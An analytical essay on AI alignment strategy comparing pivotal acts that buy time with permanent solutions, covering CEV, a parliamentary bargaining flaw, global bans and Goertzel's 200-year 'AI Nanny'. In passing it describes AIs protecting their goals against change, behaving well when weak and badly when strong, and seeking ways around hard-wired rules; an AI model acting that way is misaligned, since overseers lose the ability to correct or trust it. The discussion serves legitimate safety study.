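# Should a pivotal act buy time or end the danger for good?

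## What a pivotal act is, and the two goals it can have

In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their designers or humanity intend, a pivotal act is an action that secures a win for humanity, or makes one much more likely, and whose effect still matters in the very long run. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the term in 2015 in *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a website where he was collecting background reading for the field. He was concerned about the threat from superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain, and a win meant that humanity gets through its invention with a good future still possible. Proposed acts range from destroying the world's AI chips to signing a treaty.

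Some of these acts would only buy time, postponing the creation of dangerous superintelligence while leaving open the possibility that someone builds it later. Others aim at permanent resolution, after which nobody has to intervene again to prevent catastrophe from misaligned superintelligence, meaning superintelligence whose goals differ from those its makers intended. The two are easy to confuse because either may begin with rival projects coming to a stop. The difference matters because a drastic act does its damage at once, and if nothing useful is achieved before the delay ends, the world has suffered that damage and still faces the original danger.

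### Why look for one decisive act

The argument assumes that several actors could build superintelligence and that a failure by any one of them could be an irreversible catastrophe for everyone. If each project carried an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, to use an illustrative figure, the world would have a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe with one project, 59% with five, and 35% with ten. Advocates of pivotal acts generally put the risk per project much higher than 10%, because they expect an AI's goals to be more or less random unless someone has solved alignment, and they think most random goals would lead a superintelligence to destroy humanity.

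If that is right, one developer's caution helps very little. Rob Bensinger, a longtime MIRI writer, argues in *Comments on Manheim's “What's in a Pause?”* that, to a first approximation, the future looks no brighter if the most responsible organisations are first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas. A careful leader may avoid destroying the world yet do nothing to stop the next developer from destroying it. Yudkowsky makes the same point about stopping a careless developer, in a passage quoted in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* by Andrew Critch, who disagrees with him on this question. If FAIR, the AI laboratory of Facebook's parent company, is shut down, some "eager open-source collaborative" may destroy the world a year later. Yudkowsky concludes that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning acts that would stop everyone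 else but are modest enough that the AI performing them would be easy to make safe.

The strategy summary that MIRI shared with its *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) worked backward from a good long-run outcome and asked what would most likely have come before it. People who rush to implement one particular conception of the best possible future will probably make catastrophic mistakes, both in picturing the goal and in carrying it out, so humanity first needs a stable period in which to improve its knowledge and judgment. Before that can begin, what MIRI calls the "acute risk period" has to end. During this period, some actor could destroy the world with advanced AI or a comparable technology, such as an engineered pathogen. MIRI offered the sequence as what it would be least surprised to see if things went well, not as its own plan of action, though some readers took it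 for one.

Most people who use the phrase "pivotal act" mean any action that ends the acute risk period. This is a smaller task than deciding what the future should look like, but still an enormous one.

### The definition, and why Yudkowsky guards it

Yudkowsky's definition of a pivotal act on Arbital covers "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The word "positive" was added later. The 2015 version included events that destroyed the world as well as events that saved it. This made a question like "what is the easiest pivotal act?" nearly useless, since destroying the world is probably much easier than saving it. In late 2021 an editor, with Yudkowsky's agreement, restricted the term to good events that upset the current gameboard and called the bad ones existential catastrophes.

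Yudkowsky also calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning that he asks people not to stretch it because he expects them to want to. In his example, a funder offers grants for AI safety, and an applicant would rather write a paper he knows he can finish, say on robotic trucks and unemployment, than work on making something smarter than people safe. So the applicant argues that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and that hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Every link might hold, but trucking jobs are one of a great many things that affect how friendly countries are, and removing their effect would hardly change anyone's chance of survival. Yudkowsky considers it a sign of a strained argument when the supposed pivotal act contributes to a general good that many other things also contribute to. A machine that ran uploaded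 researchers at high speed avoids this problem, because no such researchers would exist without it.

By this standard, curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis and making a billion dollars on the stock market are not pivotal. Yudkowsky lists two borderline cases: a widely used gene therapy that brings everybody up to the equivalent of an IQ of at least 120, and a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies. He does not explain why the world government is borderline, but a plausible reason is that nobody could tell at the start whether it would last a thousand years or fall apart in twenty.

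He illustrates the definition with a deck of cards in which a few aces stand for superintelligences and the many other cards stand for lesser systems, such as chess programs and voice assistants. An ace is red if the superintelligence turns out well and black if it does not. The dealer keeps turning over cards until reaching an ace or another card that stops the deal. A joker that permanently prevents any ace from appearing would be astronomically significant, though not necessarily good. A card that shifts the aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, even though the game goes on. A card that slows the deal by 1% would not be pivotal, and neither would one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, though the second would be highly desirable.

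Slowing the deal improves the chance of a good outcome only if someone uses the extra time to turn more of the aces red. In a shuffled deck, the first ace to appear is equally likely to be any of the aces, so the chance that it is red equals the share of aces that are red. The number of other cards and the speed of the dealing don't change this. If one ace in ten is red, the chance of a good outcome is 10% whether the deal takes five years or fifty. The people who live through the extra forty-five years gain a great deal from them, but that gain is tiny when measured against a billion years.

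None of Yudkowsky's examples is an act that pauses AI development for ten years and then lets it resume, which is the case people later argued about.

### Limited AI and sovereign AI

Many proposed pivotal acts would need a powerful AI, and the kind of AI tends to depend on the act's goal. Developers build a limited AI, or task AI, to carry out a narrow task, such as preventing rival superintelligences, rather than to run the world. A sovereign AI is a superintelligence that acts in the world on its own judgment, under goals fixed at launch.

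Limited AI is appealing because its makers have less to get right. Researchers in MIRI's circle illustrate this with the task of having an AI safely place on a plate two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular level. This takes formidable technology, but not a correct theory of what humanity ought to want. Some of these researchers suspect that ending the acute risk period is about as hard as the strawberry task, and similar in kind. For Yudkowsky, the central question in limited AI research is how to find a task that is big enough to matter and narrow enough to be safe. Safety alone is easy to achieve, since he observes that Google Maps is safe in the relevant sense, and so is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, but neither will stop a hostile superintelligence. A task that is both useful and safe is hard to find because most tasks worth doing seem to require general intelligence,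 which is where the danger comes from.

A limited AI normally buys time. It holds off rival projects while it runs, but once its operators switch it off or its task expires, people still have to work out how to build a superintelligence that is safe to release. A sovereign AI is meant to end the danger permanently, and because nobody can correct it afterwards, an error in its goals would also be permanent. But the type of AI doesn't strictly determine the goal. Operators might keep a limited AI running indefinitely to hold off rivals, or use it to speed up the research that a lasting solution needs.

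A pivotal act doesn't have to involve an AI. Johannes Mayer, in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* (2023), complained that many people hear the phrase and picture a dystopian plan to "deploy AGI to take over the world". An effective treaty would also qualify, and MIRI has since moved in that direction. In its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), the institute expected to prioritize policy and communications over research, and one of its aims was an international agreement among the major governments.

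### Does a delay count? The dispute of 2022

Few people used the term before 2020, and it spread quickly after MIRI released a series of conversations between Yudkowsky and other researchers in 2021. Most readers seem to have learned its meaning from context. In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Raemon (2022) objected that people had begun to misuse the term for "things that delay AGI for a few years or decades".

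One commenter replied that a six-year delay can be pivotal if there is a second plan that produces a lasting win so long as humanity survives for six years after AGI becomes possible. Without such a plan, the delay has to last until the necessary work is finished, for example until somebody has solved alignment so completely that launching a sovereign AI is safe. The commenter preferred Yudkowsky's own proposals because they were open-ended in this way, and thought that reality often violates assumptions like "We'll be able to do very novel thing X within n years."

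The reply looks right, and the definition supports it. Yudkowsky's list of potential pivotal acts on Arbital includes preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences, and he adds that in the nice case this would be only temporary. So an act can be pivotal even if its effect is temporary. Raemon had noticed people leaving out the second half of the plan, the solution that should follow the delay. A follow-up comment in the thread reports that these people had no such solution, and that some of them, when told in person that they needed one, reacted as though it were news. This is anecdotal, but the mistake is easy to make, because the delay is the concrete part of such a plan and the research that is supposed to follow gets a single line.

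Another commenter proposed delaying AGI by ten years and using that time to solve the alignment problem. The commenter expected alignment to become much easier once people know what AGI looks like, but still to take longer than OpenAI's lead over its competitors, which the commenter put at about six months at the time. This supports seeking more time than a market leader's head start provides, but it also creates a problem for the plan. If the best research has to wait until AGI is in view, starting the delay early would use up some of the ten years on less useful research, while starting it late would leave very little room for error in timing. The plan also doesn't cover what to do if alignment is still unsolved after ten years.

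The card deck gives a rough way to value such a plan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one ace in ten is red today, and that ten years of research have a 30% chance of raising the share to nine in ten and otherwise achieve nothing. The chance of a good outcome then rises from 10% to 34% (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1). The definition doesn't settle whether that gain is pivotal, because Yudkowsky's examples jump from a gain of one percentage point, which is too small, to a gain of eighty, which is enough. The whole improvement comes from the research, so if the research had no chance of success, buying time for it would leave the odds at 10%.

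Other participants wanted to drop the term altogether. One critic argued that it draws an artificial line through a continuous range of actions and tempts people to think up heroic ones, when complex systems mostly become safe in other ways. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by intervening at a large share of the points where something could go wrong and by adding layers of defence. The critic granted that an armed team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting the reactor down, but nobody designs a plant around that. The critic preferred to look for forces that push in a good direction, such as the commercial advantage of systems that do what their users want, but conceded that this incentive may not be enough. Critch worries that a laboratory that means to burn everyone else's chips will frighten its rivals into racing to act first.

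A defender of the term, apparently Bensinger, answered that these are rules of thumb about complex situations in general. If AGI is an exception, people can't learn that from the rules, and those who rely on them too heavily die. He saw no smooth process leading from 2022 to a good future without some deliberate, major step. The two sides disagreed less about the word than about whether many small improvements can add up to safety, and neither had evidence that should move the other very far. The power plant comparison assumes that a regulator can inspect every plant and, more importantly, that the world would survive its first bad accident, whereas the defender's case assumes it would not.

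Raemon and the critic did agree on something narrower. Raemon allowed that the term might not need its all-or-nothing connotation, but insisted that humanity has to leave the acute risk period somehow, and that many helpful-sounding plans would not achieve this even in combination. The critic agreed that it is worth asking what safe end any plan implies.

A pivotal act that only buys time needs a second plan, which may turn out to be another delay. Bensinger, writing about proposals to pause AI development, thought that a few years or even months of extra time could prove decisive, but only if the world used them to put an internationally enforced pause in place. That pause would then need a second plan of its own. Eventually, one of these plans has to include work that makes superintelligence safe to build, or an arrangement that keeps it from being built for as long as that work takes.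 At a minimum, the second plan has to specify who will do the work and why they will have enough time. It also needs an exit condition, which is the date, event or finding that ends the delay and allows development to resume.

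## An AI that settles the future in one step

A sovereign AI that worked as intended would need no exit condition, because nobody would ever have to end the state it created. The best-known goal for such an AI is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. A superintelligence with this goal would do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, wherever their wishes would then agree. Yudkowsky was describing only the goal, and had not solved the separate and harder problem of getting an AI to pursue any chosen goal without wiping out humanity.

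### What the AI would compute

Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to take box B, since he would ask for that one if he knew where the diamond was. Correcting factual mistakes isn't always enough to find someone's volition. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve and claims that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is a hatred he hopes to outgrow. Without the hatred, Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

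Under CEV the AI would do this for every living person. It would model each mind in as much detail as needed and predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The last condition matters because people form their values partly by living and arguing with each other. The AI would also estimate how far to trust each prediction. It would give less weight to predictions that could easily have gone the other way by chance, wishes that contradict themselves, and conclusions so remote that the people they came from wouldn't understand them today.

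The AI would then act where it found agreement. In an example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, but people may never agree on the best pizza topping. The AI would therefore stop anyone from being turned into paperclips and stay out of the choice of topping. A strong, clear preference in 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one in 60%, so agreement is not a simple majority vote. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to require much less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about, though he worried while writing the essay that such rules would make the system too hard to change.

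He intended CEV as a starting procedure, not as the final form of the future. He called it an "initial dynamic" that would find out what people want to put in its place, which could be a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all.

### The case for doing it once

Launching such an AI would end the acute risk period. It would be powerful enough to stop anyone else from destroying the world, and humanity's extrapolated wishes are more likely to agree on preventing that than on almost anything else. The same AI could deal with engineered pathogens and whatever dangerous technology came next, so humanity's safety wouldn't depend on any later government or research team succeeding. This assumes that the AI comes first, or at least before a hostile superintelligence has grown too strong to contain.

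Permanent protection avoids a second dangerous transition, from the protected period to a world with superintelligence. If, for illustration, launching a limited AI and launching a sovereign each carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, doing both would succeed 81% of the time, while launching only the sovereign would succeed 90% of the time.

But there is little reason to expect the risks to be equal. Suppose a sovereign built in a hurry fails 50% of the time, a limited AI 20%, and a sovereign built after decades of undisturbed research 10%. The two-step route then succeeds 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9), against 50% for the single step. Skipping a transition lowers the overall chance of success if it makes the remaining one much more dangerous.

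Yudkowsky moved toward a two-step plan. Arbital presents CEV, the best-known plan for settling the future in one step, as a goal for a project's second AI. It recommends that the first be a limited AI that buys time by performing some relatively simple pivotal act, at least if AGI is twenty years away or less. CEV gives an AI an open-ended mission and a goal that refers back to itself, and even a phrase like "know more" may be too complicated to specify without a capable AI's help. Getting all of this right on the first attempt at smarter-than-human intelligence seemed improbable.

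### Which errors would be permanent

An AI that can protect its goals has a reason to do so, because a successor with different goals would do less to achieve them. The result could be value lock-in, where one set of values governs the future and nobody can revise it. Arbital illustrates the danger with the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to fill the future with glorious deaths in battle. A longer list of principles would not remove the problem. Yudkowsky imagines a designer who gives an AI ten moral principles, although human psychology has hundreds of drives. Even if the AI got those ten roughly right, it would override everything the designer had left out, perhaps protecting people from harm by taking away their liberty.

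CEV is an attempt to avoid this. Yudkowsky thought its programmers would not need to get everything right the first time, because the AI would correct any mistake that people would recognise on reflection, such as one about the moral status of animals. This advantage over a fixed list doesn't extend to errors in the correcting procedure itself, because the programmers still choose whose minds the AI extrapolates and how it settles disagreements. The people who gain from a mistake in those choices will have extra influence over whether to fix it.

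Yudkowsky saw this problem in a rival proposal, an AI that fulfils each person's extrapolated wishes separately. He rejected it as a starting point because nobody under it could change the rules for everyone, so mistakes in those rules would last forever. People under a collective procedure could still choose to move to an individual one.

Whose minds to include is also unsettled. Arbital favours including everyone now alive, with equal weight, because this boundary is simple and takes in everyone who might object. A commenter on the page replies that others could argue just as well for counting past generations, or for weighting people by their current influence. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, which gives them a reason not to cooperate.

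As a safeguard, Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome before launch and answer only yes or no. Programmers who could adjust the result would in effect be taking over the world, but he thought they could legitimately switch the AI off. Judging would be hard because even a good future may look appalling to someone today. For example, most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000. Yudkowsky expected the AI to be "set irrevocably in motion" after the final approval.

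### The flaw in the parliamentary version

One published version of CEV contained a serious error in how the AI would settle disagreements. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the method in *Moral uncertainty* (2009) as a way for one person to decide how to act when unsure which moral theory is correct. He imagined a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. To keep a theory with 51% of the seats from deciding everything, he had the delegates act as though the parliament picked its decision at random, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. The option with the most votes actually always wins, but the delegates don't know this. Someone who gave 90% probability to egoism and 10% to utilitarianism might then live selfishly but donate some income to research on existential risks.

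Arbital applied the model to people's extrapolated wishes, partly so that a minority who cared strongly about animals could protect them. However, the delegates expect that if they fail to reach a deal, there will be a lottery in which anyone might become dictator. Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* used a thought experiment to show that the prospect of this lottery gives extra power to people who want to hurt others. Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in a 2023 note on Arbital.

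Bostrom supposes that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that for their victims this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven counts as +1, nothing at all as 0 and hell as −100, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to an ordinary person. This is slightly worse than nothing, so the other 99% would do better to give the whole future to the 1% in exchange for being left unharmed. If hell were 10,000 times as bad as heaven is good, the lottery would be worth about −99, and ordinary people would accept a great deal of suffering to escape a 1% chance of hell. Bostrom does not specify the bargaining in enough detail to show how much the 1% would extract.

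The lottery does less harm in Bostrom's original setting, because few people give any credence to a moral theory that values torment for its own sake. But among eight billion people, some probably want others to suffer. A defender of CEV could answer that these people would lose that desire if they knew more and had grown up further with everyone else. Yudkowsky hoped for something similar in 2004, but conceded it was "a real possibility" that humanity would be mostly selfish even after extrapolation. To address this, Cederborg proposed giving each person meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that concern her.

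In *A short summary of what I have been posting about*, Cederborg takes the fourteen years between Bostrom's post and Yudkowsky's note as evidence that an AI's proposed goals are hard to analyse. The delay is weaker evidence about what a team on the verge of launch would miss, since nobody was close to building such an AI and few people had reason to check its goals. A Last Judge who saw a future full of torment would presumably refuse to approve it. But Cederborg argues in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* that being able to give an AI a chosen goal is different from being able to find faults in that goal, just as an engineer who can put someone on the moon may be bad at predicting how this will affect society. He adds that disputes among the people in charge could lead them to launch before anyone had checked the goal. Yudkowsky was harsher, judging that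 anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, potentially including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

### A permanent ban

A ban on superintelligence would also be a permanent resolution if it held forever. Its attraction is that nobody would need to specify humanity's values. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, rank possible outcomes on five levels and count a world without advanced AI as the lowest acceptable one. Above it they place a civilisation much like today's that enjoys AI's benefits, and above that a world in which a benevolent superintelligence achieves more good than people can now imagine.

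A permanent ban on superintelligence could do great harm even if humanity survived indefinitely. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Nobody knows whether people need superintelligence to reach most of what they could become. If they do, a permanent ban would be an existential catastrophe under this definition, but if they could get there by slower means, it would mainly delay them.

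Someone who took the first view, and thought that a world under a ban would achieve 1% of the possible value, might prefer a sovereign with only a 2% chance of success if every failure were worth zero. But if one failure in fifty produced the hell in Yudkowsky's example, the sovereign's expected value would fall from 0.02 to about −1.9, far below the ban's 0.01. The parliamentary flaw is one way a sovereign could do exactly what its designers specified and still produce something worse than extinction.

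A ban also needs enforcement. Turchin and colleagues think an effective agency to enforce it would amount to a world government for containing AI, with the authority to use force, possibly including nuclear weapons. In 2019 they saw little chance of such an agency without a spectacular accident, such as an AI-based virus crashing hundreds of aircraft into nuclear power plants. As long as people run the ban, they can repeal it. This makes the ban less reliable as a permanent solution but reduces the potential loss, since a later generation could still build superintelligence after learning how to do so safely.

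### Permanent safety with values left open

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill take an intermediate position. Ord, who worked with Bostrom on the parliamentary model, argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity should first reach "existential security", where existential risk is low and stays low. It should then spend a long time working out what kind of future to aim for, and only afterwards start building it. Ord and MacAskill call the middle stage the long reflection, and MacAskill defends a similar ordering in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The reflection might last centuries or far longer. Ten thousand years would be 0.001% of a billion-year future, so even a very slow debate would be a small loss if it improved the result.

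Permanent existential security requires a risk that keeps falling. Even a constant risk of 0.1% per century leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 100,000 years. If the risk instead began at 1% and halved every century, the total over all future time would be about 2%.

A sovereign AI with fixed values decides both that humanity will survive and what its future will be for. Ord and MacAskill want to settle the first permanently and leave the second open. This makes sense because extinction can't be corrected, whereas a civilisation that survives with mistaken values can still find and correct its mistake, unless someone has made those values impossible to change.

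CEV differs less from the long reflection than it first appears to. It would have an AI predict the outcome of the deliberation that people would carry out themselves in the long reflection. The prediction would be faster, but people would receive conclusions without having worked through the reasons, and might not be able to tell an error from a surprising insight. Yudkowsky wanted CEV to govern "not forever, but to give humanity a breathing space to grow up". A CEV of that kind would itself provide existential security while people did their own reflecting.

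### Does lasting safety need a lasting enforcer?

The main objection to the long reflection is that as long as people know how to build superintelligence, or could work it out, someone must stop them from doing so prematurely. This seems to require what Bostrom named a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. If it could protect the reflection for ten thousand years, it could also censor the debate or refuse to let it end, causing the value lock-in that the reflection was supposed to prevent.

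MacAskill acknowledges a version of this problem, which he calls the lock-in paradox: society may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. A narrow mandate, under which the enforcer blocks only technologies that could destroy the world, would help, but it may still require very broad powers. An agency that can find a hidden AI project anywhere needs access to much of the world's computing, and one that can overrule a nuclear-armed state has force that it could use for other purposes.

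Power could also be divided among many AIs. Turchin and colleagues describe a network of AIs that keep one another in balance and together prevent any rogue AI from taking over. No single agency would then control the reflection, but the policing would still have to last, and the AIs could fail together if they shared a flaw or agreed to cooperate against humanity. Policing would be less demanding if alignment research made safe superintelligence easier to build than the dangerous kind, but someone would still have to deal with developers who wanted the dangerous kind.

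The objection therefore shows that existential security needs lasting enforcement, unless the means of destroying the world somehow disappear. But it gives no reason to choose between a sovereign and a ban, because both need it. It matters more whether people could replace the enforcer. Its designers' mistakes would be permanent if nobody could, but a faction that wanted superintelligence early might remove a replaceable one. An AI guardian with a fixed term is one compromise, since it could be very hard to overthrow during its term but would have to give up power on a known date.

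## An AI guardian with a 200-year term

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed an AI guardian with a 200-year term. It would delay what he calls the Singularity, a runaway process in which each generation of AI builds a more intelligent one, while people worked out how to start that process safely. He called the guardian a nanny because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then leaves.

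Goertzel didn't like the idea much. He hates bosses and wanted the Singularity as soon as possible, but he thought nobody had any idea how to build an AI that would keep good values while making itself vastly more intelligent. He compared the Nanny to government, which he also considers odious but necessary.

Goertzel's Nanny would be a mildly superhuman AI, by which he means about as far above people as people are above apes. It would watch the world through surveillance systems, online and in physical space, and act through a huge force of robots, as well as robot factories and self-driving cars. Its designers would strongly inhibit it from changing its goals or rapidly raising its intelligence. It would have to block any technology that threatened its ability to do its job, and help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods. It would avoid actions that a strong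 majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance, and stay open to the suggestion that it was misinterpreting its instructions. Within 200 years, it would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI.

### Why the guardian steps down

Goertzel rests the case on five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology, even if they want to.
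2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology worldwide and head off disasters.
4. An AI Nanny is significantly easier to build than a technology that would very probably launch a good Singularity.
5. A permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable.

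The first four are factual claims, and Goertzel thinks all of them are likely. The fifth is a value judgement, and it's the only one that makes the arrangement temporary. Someone who accepts the other four but doesn't want superintelligence at all has just as good a reason to build a guardian that never steps down.

In Goertzel's follow-up paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), a Nanny could either delay the Singularity until humanity understands it better or forestall it "eternally". Goertzel was responding to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had argued that superintelligence will arrive within centuries unless something prevents it. The obstacles Chalmers describes in *The Singularity* include "motivational defeaters", cases in which people or AIs lose interest in building more intelligent successors or decide against it. A Nanny would prevent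 individual developers from overruling such a decision.

Goertzel calls the figure of 200 years "somewhat arbitrary" and says he picked it for convenience of discussion. It is much shorter than the ten thousand years a long reflection might take, but whether it already counts as "very long" under the fifth premise depends on how much someone wants what comes afterwards. Goertzel wants it very much, and his hopes include making many copies of himself, some of which would merge with far more powerful minds.

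The first premise fits awkwardly with the plan. Goertzel doubts that countries can halt dangerous technology through restraint, because if the United States stopped developing AI, China and Russia would probably see an opportunity. In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), agrees that humanity is unlikely to halt technological progress voluntarily. Yet installing a Nanny would require either one party to impose it on everyone else or the most powerful governments to cooperate more closely than they do today. If governments could agree to let an AI police the planet, they could probably also agree to restrict AI research.

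The second and third premises offer a way out of this difficulty. An agreement to build a Nanny has to survive only until launch, while a ban run by people has to survive two centuries of elections, coups and wars as evading it gets easier. The agreement has this advantage because nobody can withdraw from it after launch, which is also its most alarming feature.

### Research under surveillance

Goertzel gives the Nanny no goal of working on alignment and leaves that research to people, although the Nanny would be the most capable researcher on Earth. This makes some sense, because people who relied on the Nanny to design its successor would have to check work they might not understand. But research during the delay would then progress only as fast as people can do it.

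That research would have the great advantage that no rival project could overtake it. Some of the researchers might also live through the whole term and be able to correct their own early mistakes, since the Nanny would be helping to abolish involuntary death.

It is less clear how freely researchers could work. An AI capable of taking over from the Nanny could also threaten it, so the Nanny's instruction to block threatening technologies seems to cover the successor they are supposed to develop. A strict reading of that instruction would stop their work, while a looser one would allow theory and experiments with weaker systems but no full-scale test. The first full-scale test of the successor would then be the handover. Two centuries of preparation would help, but alignment researchers worry particularly about AIs that behave well when weak and badly when strong, and experiments on weak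 systems might never expose that problem. Goertzel doesn't say which research the Nanny should allow.

The researchers would also depend on the Nanny's own goals being right. Goertzel's whole reply to the objection that someone might notice a fatal flaw just after launch, when nobody could undo it, is "Oops." The Nanny's openness to correction covers misinterpreted instructions, but not bad instructions that it has understood correctly. Goertzel concedes that it might misinterpret even the instruction to be open-minded.

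Another danger is a secret override that makes the Nanny obey its developers. Goertzel suggests that they would be afraid to install one, because anyone who suspected it might capture and torture them for the password. This could deter developers before launch, but afterwards the Nanny could protect whoever held the password. His other suggestion, an open, international and democratic development process, is more promising because it would give outsiders a chance to find the override before launch.

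### A date or a condition

The instruction for year 200 requires only that the successor be more intelligent. The Nanny could literally satisfy it by handing control of the world to a hostile superintelligence. Goertzel obviously doesn't intend that, and the inhibition against doing what a strong majority would oppose might prevent it. But then two of the Nanny's goals would conflict at the handover, and he doesn't say which should take priority.

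If the hard problems remain unsolved in year 200, Goertzel would relaunch the Nanny for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for giving up control. This is sensible, but someone would need the authority to do it. Unless the Nanny's designers had provided for renewal, people would have to persuade an AI with fixed goals to ignore its deadline. They might get around this by building a slightly more intelligent Nanny with a fresh 200-year term, since it would count as a more intelligent AI. But that loophole would also allow an endless series of Nannies, which the fifth premise was meant to rule out.

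Goertzel considers the possibility that researchers learn how to build a safe superintelligence after only 20 years, and accepts that humanity would then have to wait another 180. He argues that people could be patient because they would be safe and having a good time. His wording, "within 200 years", would permit an earlier handover, but someone would then have to decide when the successor was ready, a decision that a fixed date avoids.

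The fixed end date could also restart the race that the Nanny had suppressed. For most of the term, there would be little external time pressure, meaning pressure to hurry because of rival projects. As year 200 approached, however, every government or movement with its own idea of a good future would want its candidate to take over, since the successor might rule permanently. A group whose design needed ten more years of testing would have a strong reason to claim that it was finished. The last decades could therefore bring internal time pressure, which comes from disputes among the people who control the delay. The date wouldn't cause this if everyone expected a renewal, but then it wouldn't be much of a deadline.

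The alternative is to end the delay when a condition is met. The LessWrong wiki's entry on the idea lists this as one of three options, alongside a set date and a permanent delay. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Michael Bess (2020) would welcome a delay that lasted until humanity could guarantee that strong AI was safe and secure. He doesn't expect this to happen, because strong AI would give its makers immense power and arms races are hard to resist. A Nanny would remove much of that difficulty by making everyone wait until the condition was met.

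Suppose, for illustration, that each year of research has a 1% chance of producing a safe design. There would be a 13% chance that nobody had one when the guardian's 200-year term ended. In the other 87% of cases, the finished design would have sat unused for about 130 years on average. Ending the term when a safe design is ready, instead of on a fixed date, would avoid both failures if its readiness were judged perfectly.

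Nobody would judge it perfectly, though. If a panel reviewed one unsafe design a year and had a 1% chance of wrongly approving each, the chance of at least one wrong approval would reach about 40% after 50 years, assuming the errors were independent. The panel could do better if it learned from its reviews, or worse if political pressure grew. A fixed term avoids these repeated chances to make a fatal mistake, but concentrates the pressure on a single decision. A condition that demands a guarantee of safety may instead never be met, which would make the delay permanent without anyone having chosen that.

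It seems better to combine the two by setting a minimum term before any handover, then testing a candidate successor at long intervals and keeping the Nanny in place whenever one fails. If people can't agree, Goertzel's design hands over control by default, which protects them from a guardian that never leaves. But if a bad successor would mean extinction, keeping the Nanny is the safer default, even though it gives up some of the protection that the fifth premise was supposed to provide.

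### Is a guardian easier to align than its successor?

All of this assumes that people can build a safe Nanny. According to the same LessWrong entry, Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon argued that this would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a "Friendly" AI, an older name for a fully aligned superintelligence.

The Nanny's goals partly support this objection. To avoid what a strong majority would oppose "if they knew", it has to predict what people would want with better information, which is a small part of what CEV would have an AI do for Fred and his box. To abolish involuntary death, it has to tell a free choice to die from one made under pressure. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), a survey of proposed safeguards, Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that the Nanny's goals would have to be precise enough to stop other AIs from taking control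 without harming human interests. They find it unclear how much easier these goals would be to define than those of a less constrained AI, and conclude that the Nanny is promising but may not work.

A designer could drop the welfare goals and build a guardian that only blocked dangerous AI. This would leave fewer values to specify, but people would keep dying of disease during the term, and Goertzel's case for patience would be much weaker. The designer would still have to specify how much force the guardian could use against a suspected laboratory and what it should do about the people inside.

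Goertzel's best reply is that keeping an AI's goals stable while it radically redesigns itself raises hard philosophical and technical problems that may not be fully solvable. He also sees an almost irreducible uncertainty in creating something massively more intelligent than oneself. A Nanny that stays roughly as it was built avoids these problems, so he regards it as "merely" a very difficult and very large engineering project. This works well against the claim he was answering, that a Nanny would be harder to build than a self-improving AI that stays friendly. But Muehlhauser and Salamon's claim is more modest, and it could be true even if goal stability is the hardest problem and a Nanny avoids it.

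The reply also depends on the Nanny staying as it was built. In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, which discusses superhuman AI in general, Muehlhauser argues that such an AI would look for ways around hard-wired rules that kept it from achieving its goals. Goertzel thinks that arguments of this kind apply to agents that evolved through competition, and doubts that they apply to carefully engineered ones. Muehlhauser has the stronger argument, because it requires only an agent that plans well and a rule that gets in its way, and so applies regardless of how the agent came to exist.

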